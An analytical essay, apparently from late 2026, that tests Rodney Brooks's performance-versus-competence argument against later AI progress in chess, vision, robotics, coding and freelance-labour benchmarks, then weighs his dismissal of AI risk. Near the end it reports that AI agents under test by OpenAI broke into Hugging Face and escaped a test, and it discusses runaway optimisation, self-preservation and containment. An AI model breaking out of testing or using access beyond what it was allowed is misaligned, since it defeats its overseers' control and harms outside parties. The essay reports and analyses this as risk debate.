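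QUEEN's explanations are less impressive than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, and gave its own explanations 3.61. Neither score is very reliable. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier method that also used a language model as judge, and it rated 40 per cent of 264 commentaries highly for relevance, though at least half the factual claims in each were false. Neither they nor Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether people play better after reading the explanations.

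Even so, QUEEN makes it hard to defend Brooks's strongest statement about chess, that making brute-force programs play better "gets us no closer to competence in chess". Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to filter out bad moves throughout training. In one version of QUEEN, they also replaced the first set of explanations, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, with sentences built from an older Stockfish scoring formula. That version was stronger at each of the four stages they compared. A conventional engine's scoring formula therefore contained some usable reasons for its moves, although no engine of 2014 had a good way to put them into words.

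### The baby and the stuffed toy

Brooks's second example was a system that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. He wrote that it had no information about a baby's structure or where the baby was in the picture, only a probability for each pixel. It could mislabel a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and a robot could not use its output to work out where to reach to pick the baby up.

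Brooks was right about some of the systems of 2014. Google's captioning system used one network to turn the whole photograph into a single list of numbers and a second to turn that list into a sentence, with no explicit record of where anything was. But R-CNN, a Berkeley program published the same year, did locate objects. It proposed about 2,000 rectangular regions in a picture, ran a neural network on each, and returned labelled boxes around the things it recognised. Stanford's captioning system used R-CNN to match phrases to parts of the picture. Brooks's claim that "today's algorithm" could not find the baby was too broad when he made it, though a box around a baby doesn't show how its arms and legs fit together.

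He also said that researchers were trying to add "focus of attention" to deep learning, but that nobody knew how long this would take or whether it would work. The idea succeeded very quickly. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had described a translation program that gave different weights to the words of the original sentence for each word it wrote. In February 2015, a month after Brooks's essay, another group that included Cho and Bengio used the same approach to caption photographs. When their program wrote "baby", it could give most weight to the part of the photograph showing the baby.

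In most current models, the network produces a query vector q for the word it is processing, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each part of the input. The weight of part i is exp(q·kᵢ/√d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the parts, where d is the number of entries in q. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. "Attention Is All You Need", a June 2017 paper by a group mostly from Google, introduced the transformer, which is built almost entirely from this operation. Brooks now names it as the key paper behind large language models. By 2020 researchers were also using transformers on images, by cutting a picture into small squares and treating the squares like words.

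Attention doesn't by itself capture spatial structure, which Brooks had listed as a separate problem. The calculation above gives the same result if the parts of the input change places, so engineers have to add information about position.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested something close to the collage in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They took silhouettes of animals, flipped the top half of each from left to right, and rejoined it to the bottom half. This kept the local details of the outline but changed the overall shape. People became worse at recognising the animals, while the networks did about as well as before, which suggests that the networks had been relying on local details. Making the networks more like the brain did not help. Seven years after the essay, this part of Brooks's description still held for ordinary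 image classifiers.

It holds less well for newer models. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Fenil Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures from the same pieces, arranged so that each picture showed a different object. A model that uses only the pieces cannot get both right. Among 86 models, the best were transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text. This result fits Baker and Elder's guess that networks would need training on more than naming objects. Neither experiment used a collage of baby parts, though, so the best models might still label one as a baby.

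### The Frisbee questions

In 2017 Brooks made the same point with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the picture can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw it and how many people play at once, whether it is edible, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather is suitable. Brooks wrote that image-labelling systems had "no chance" of answering these questions, which was true almost by definition because they could only produce labels. Other research programs could already answer simple questions about photographs, though not very well.

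Current general-purpose multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, answer all six easily. In a typical design, one network turns the photograph into a set of vectors, and a language model uses attention to draw on them as it writes. QUEEN has the same basic design, with a chess position in place of the photograph.

Five of the six questions are about Frisbees and people in general, so a language model could answer them without seeing the photograph. Only the question about the weather depends on it, and a careful answer would include the caveat that the photograph may not be from today. The image-labelling systems mostly lacked ordinary knowledge about the world, and engineers supplied it by connecting them to language models trained on a great deal of text. A correct label from a current multimodal model is a fairly good reason to expect correct answers to the other questions,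 though Brooks had said that a correct label was no reason to expect them.

### Robot hands

Brooks's baby example ended with a robot that had to pick up the baby, hold its bottle and change its diaper. He returned to the problem of hands in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, where he argued that companies such as Tesla and Figure could not teach humanoid robots to use their hands well just by training them on videos of people doing chores.

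Supporters of this approach point out that learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replied that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem, based on how people hear, see or write. Speech programs, for instance, split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

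People rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure sensors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it, but about four times as long when her fingertips were numbed. This is good evidence that touch makes people faster, but she could still light the match with numb fingertips. A robot with cameras and no sense of touch might also manage some tasks slowly, and Brooks accepts that robots can already fold towels and T-shirts without touch.

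For a harder test, he pointed to fifteen tasks proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Three months later, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done several of them. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch, and they had trained on demonstrations of each task. This result weakens the argument that such tasks require touch, but it is less convincing as evidence of general dexterity, because a person doesn't need new demonstrations for every chore.

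Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of late 2025, research teams competed to have a robot complete 50 household tasks in simulated homes. The winning entry earned about 26 per cent of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Because the homes were simulated and robot learning is moving quickly, this is an indirect and dated measure of what robots can do in real homes.

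Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around the steps and clutter of almost any American home. He dismissed the homes in humanoid demonstrations as "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways. He also wrote that nobody had reliably shown a robot helping an elderly person with even one task such as washing or getting out of bed. Such tasks are about as close as current research comes to changing a diaper. Brooks knows this field well, and iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But he isn't a neutral judge, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids.

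### Which claims have failed

Brooks's claims have held up longest for machines that have to handle things in unfamiliar places, and have mostly failed where a system could get what it lacked from text, images or recorded games.

| Claim | When Brooks made it | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All chess programs use brute-force tree search | Nearly right | Failed |
| Chess programs cannot explain their moves | Largely right | Failed, though many explanations contain errors |
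| Chess programs can teach only as sparring partners | Largely right | Partly failed: grandmasters learned from examples that researchers selected |
| An image labeller does not know where the baby is | Right about some captioning systems, wrong about object detectors | Failed |
| A collage of body parts could fool it | Probably right | Uncertain: the best models are much better at overall shape |
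| An image labeller cannot answer the Frisbee questions | Right | Failed for multimodal models |
| An image system cannot guide a robot to pick up, feed or change a baby | Right | Stands for babies, but such systems now guide robots through simpler chores |
| Humanoids will not become dexterous by training on video alone | Made in 2025 | Stands so far |

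## Does the argument show that progress will be slow and the danger small?

Brooks concluded from his argument that people overestimate what machines will do "in the next few decades" and that fears of runaway AI have no good basis. He blamed the fears on "category errors in fungibility of capabilities". In his view, frightened people treat a machine's skill at labelling photographs as if it were interchangeable with skill at running the world. He compared them to people who see better engines and expect warp drives.

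A warp drive, the faster-than-light engine of science fiction, would need physics that nobody has, and better piston engines bring it no closer. But nobody knows whether a warp drive is possible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is. Brooks accepted this in 2017, when he wrote that he would never have gone into AI if he had thought it impossible in principle. Better engines also led to something new, the aeroplane. Someone who predicted it in the 1890s because petrol engines were getting lighter would have been right, although somebody still had to invent the controls. The difference between performance and competence doesn't settle whether deep learning is more like the engine before the aeroplane or the engine before the warp drive. That depends on what else is missing and how hard it is to find.

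### From the present to the next few decades

A forecast needs a rate of progress as well as a starting point. Suppose people rate AI at 40 on a scale where a competent human scores 100, but its true score is 10. They expect it to gain 2 points a year, so they predict a score of 60 in ten years. If it actually gains 6 points a year, it will reach 70. They will have underestimated future AI by 10 points, even though they overestimated today's by 30. Brooks's conclusion about the coming decades therefore also requires the premise that the missing abilities will arrive slowly.

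Brooks's essay gives little support for the conclusion that progress will be slow and the danger small, since he admitted that nobody knew how long the work on deep learning would take. He recalled that many researchers had been sure backpropagation had no future. They were wrong, but he added that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. This is a good reason to be equally distrustful of anyone who is confident that human-level AI is near or that it is far away.

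In his 2017 essay Brooks quoted the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He thought this probably applied to AI and that the open question was how long the long run would be. He also called deep learning's success an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and said that no law determines how often such events happen. That's true, but it doesn't show that they will be rare.

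### "The next few hundred years"

Brooks had been much firmer two months before the Edge essay. In a post of 11 November 2014, republished on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that if researchers were "spectacularly lucky", they would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. By intentionality he meant roughly having aims and acting on them.

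Brooks argued that a successfully malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He compared building these abilities with landing a winged aircraft on a branch. Birds do this all the time, but engineers had only just managed it after more than a century of powered flight, and had needed better mathematics as well as faster computers. He thought each of the three abilities would be harder still, so he expected building them to take "most likely, centuries".

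One problem that took a century is weak evidence of how long three others will take. The list of obstacles is also open to challenge, since a machine that does harm over computer networks may not need hands. And one of the obstacles was temporary. In 2014 Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect the kind of knowledge in Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to a robot like the Roomba. Many people are now trying. By January 2026 Brooks was listing vision-language-action models, which link language and images to a robot's movements, among the field's "darling" technologies, though he thinks they are overhyped.

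The post also gives reason to doubt its own estimate of "centuries". Brooks called the time scale of AI "a completely open question" and cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' dates looked no different from non-experts', and predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever people made them. Brooks concluded that people just guess. If so, his own estimate was also a guess, and the Edge essay is more defensible for leaving it out.

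### A page of code

Brooks made a claim that is easier to check in 2017, when he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He was arguing against the idea that AI would soon improve itself by rewriting its own code.

The claim is now badly out of date. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 runs cost $75 in total. Few students could attempt such tasks after a month. Current models can also explain, fix and extend programs much longer than a page. Teachers use these same tasks to find out whether a student understands a program, so the models' success counts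 against the objection that they don't understand the code.

Brooks has partly changed his view on this. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling Apple software functions that did not exist. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had made real progress, though in a "narrow use field". "Narrow" understates the importance of coding, which people use to build nearly all other software, including AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which models write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. In *Import AI 464* (2026), he called such tests a meaningful signal of how well AI systems can build themselves. Writing fast kernels is only part of AI research, so the test doesn't show that a model could do all of it, but Brooks's stated reason for thinking self-improvement is a long way off no longer holds.

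### The dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions with dates, so that people could hold him to them, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three kinds of date: "by" a year, "no earlier than" a year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard*, explained the marking. "By 2018" is right if the thing happened by the end of that year, and "no earlier than 2019" is right if it had not happened by then. These are the rows on AI and robotics, with what he had written about them by July 2026:

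| Prediction | Date | Brooks's comment, or position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Already happening when he wrote |
| The technical press reports its limits | By 2018 | Date passed |
| The popular press says its era is over | By 2020 | Date passed |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Impossible to date exactly |
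| An agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Not before 2023, but by 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers stop measuring AI by the Turing test and Asimov's laws | Not before 2022 | Happened |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
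| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use 2028 | Right, called early |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demonstration not before 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
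| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions, including those about cars and spaceflight, had held up "pretty well" and were a little too optimistic overall. In July he marked every remaining date before 2030, including the two for robots in 2028, because he saw no chance of either robot arriving in time.

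Of the 20 dates in the table, 14 set only an earliest year. Such a prediction can fail only if the technology arrives too soon, so it counts as right even if the technology never arrives. In July Brooks wrote that he had been "way too optimistic" about research funding for elder care, and a few sentences later that he had been right. He expects to mark his dates for people living on Mars as "having been not wrong", although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic.

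Brooks still deserves some credit for these dates, because many people were promising more. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. He defines "self-driving" strictly, though, and refuses to call Waymo's taxis fully self-driving because remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. In 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like something he had not expected before 2032.

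Some of Brooks's scoring in the AI table is debatable too. He counts large language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, but they are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the scorecard. He may be too hard on himself about conversational agents. He says they still lack proper long-term memory, though ChatGPT has been able to save facts about its users since 2024.

A larger problem is that the table has no row on when a program would write useful software or solve an open problem in mathematics. Six rows concern robots, and five concern the opinions of academics, journalists and investors. Brooks's record is good evidence that he judges robots well, but little evidence of how well he judges the areas where AI has advanced fastest.

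Brooks's best case for slow change is based on how long technologies take to develop and spread, so it doesn't depend on his argument about competence. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates research, hype, large-scale use and economic change. He estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that technologies have needed over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different". ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, which is hard to reconcile with his twenty-year estimate, although trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. Slow adoption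 limits AI's effect on the economy, but it is weak evidence about what the best systems can do.

### Test scores and paid work

If Brooks is right about performance and competence, a model could do very well on tests and badly at jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tries to measure performance on jobs directly. It uses 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026). The work includes architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

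| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first result supports Brooks. By October 2025 language models already did very well in examinations and programming contests, but a client who hired one because of those results would have been disappointed 39 times out of 40. A smaller gap remains. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92 per cent of the Rails runs in September 2026, yet Fable 5.2, released two months later, still did worse than the professional in well over half the freelance projects.

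The speed of progress is harder to reconcile with his forecast. In thirteen months the best score rose from about 6 projects in 240 to about 99. Anthropic, which published the November figure, gave about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the lead belongs to one model. But even 21 per cent is eight times the score at launch. Nobody can safely assume that scores will keep rising at this rate, because the remaining projects may be harder. Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while real jobs also involve finding out what the client wants and dealing with changes of mind.

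### Danger without haste or malice

The conclusion that the danger is small needs different premises. Brooks has to show that people fear runaway AI because they generalise from performances, and that they have no better reason. Even then he would have shown only that the fears lack support, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

In November 2014, before Brooks's essay appeared, Stuart Russell answered him in the Edge discussion of Lanier's talk. Russell retold the story of Rutherford and Szilárd, which he used again in January, and wrote that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough is sometimes measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". But Szilárd did not demonstrate the release of neutrons from uranium until March 1939, more than five years after he had the idea, and the first nuclear explosion came in 1945. The story is a fair reply to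 "centuries", but it also shows that a working device can come years after the idea.

Russell also put his worry about incomplete goals in mathematical terms. The worry does not require the machine to be conscious or have evil intent. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory manager has £10 million to divide between output, x, and safety, y, so that x + y = 10. If the objective is only to maximise x, the best solution is x = 10 and y = 0, because every pound spent on safety is a pound less for output. Russell added Omohundro's point about self-preservation and resources.

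Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied to other participants in the discussion but not to Brooks by name. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), he denied that the case for concern rested on exponential progress or on human-level AI being about 20 years away. He cited a survey in which the median answers from the most-cited living AI scientists gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. He and Bostrom thought it would probably come later than these estimates. They wanted to start work on safety early because they expected the problem to take decades.

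Muehlhauser also denied that anyone at MIRI expected AI to hate people, and gave a version of the paper-clip example in which the machine's only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. Brooks's 2014 post was about malevolent AI, so it doesn't answer this argument. The Edge essay doesn't answer it either, because Muehlhauser, like Bostrom, inferred nothing from what machines could do in 2014. But he assumed that a superhuman machine would pursue a fixed goal single-mindedly, and Brooks could reasonably have asked why anyone would build one like that.

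### Brooks's answers of 2017

In his 2017 essay, Brooks addressed misaligned goals, writing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people had set it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the machine might understand the harm perfectly well. If its goal left out something people value, the machine would have no reason to treat losing that thing as a problem.

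Russell has the stronger argument here. People who understand that an action hurts others are usually somewhat reluctant to do it, and Brooks assumed that the same would be true of a machine. In 2015 he had warned against this kind of inference from human abilities. In his favor, a system that understands people well can also work out what they meant by a badly worded instruction. It is therefore less likely to turn the world into paper clips by taking an instruction too literally, though it would still have to act on what it understands.

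Brooks also argued that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them, although horses have desires of their own and are far stronger than people. But the worry about superintelligence is that machines would plan better than people, which horses do not.

Brooks made a stronger point when he complained that imagined machines tend to have no limits. If Isaac Newton saw an iPhone, he might think it would work forever without charging. People who warn of superintelligence can likewise give it any power that would support their argument. But Brooks also asked whether Newton would guess that the phone could let him talk to people anywhere in the world. Presumably he wouldn't, so someone who doesn't understand a technology can also underestimate it.

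Brooks's most useful argument was that trouble would come gradually. Long before any machine wanted to destroy humanity, he wrote, there would be belligerent machines, and before those there would be "really grumpy" ones and merely annoying ones. People would gain experience and change both the machines and the world around them. He expected physical equipment to slow things down too, since factories still run on control systems designed in the 1960s and need technicians to rewire them. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by an unforeseen machine, but the argument depends on people noticing the early trouble and responding to it properly, and on the trouble growing slowly enough for that. The delay from rewiring factories also doesn't apply to a program that acts through computers already connected to the internet.

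### Limits on machines and on trust in them

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, agreed with Brooks that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident. His *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) lists four steps that a system would have to repeat to cause one: run experiments on the world, discover new shortcuts for hard computations, use them to design new computers or algorithms, and give those creations the freedom and resources to do the same. He considered only the last step dangerous and knew of no system that had taken it. He proposed limiting the resources that machines can pass on, which he called easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

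These conditions are more useful than a general test of competence because people can check them one at a time. In 2015 Dietterich wrote that hardly anyone used AI to design new algorithms, but by 2026 models were doing so regularly. Preventing a chain reaction therefore depends more on limiting AI's resources and access. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was not the kind of chain reaction Dietterich described, and it fits Brooks's expectation that milder trouble would come first. But it makes "easy" look much too confident, and it is hard to call fears of losing control "not even remotely well grounded" after agents have got out of a test.

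The mistake Brooks described can itself be dangerous. In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015) give the example of a lender whose algorithm has learned from millions of small consumer loans. It does very well on those but may fail on a few thousand complicated business loans. If an executive asks whether an algorithm that works in Britain will also work in Brazil, nobody can give a satisfactory answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought people might eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but should first worry about giving machines decisions "that they don't have the intelligence to make".

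Here the gap between performance and competence is a reason for concern. If people overestimate machines as much as Brooks believed, they will hand decisions to them too early, and the harm will come from machines less capable than people think. Brooks has since come close to this view. For the decade to 2036, he predicts that useful language models will need many mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet.
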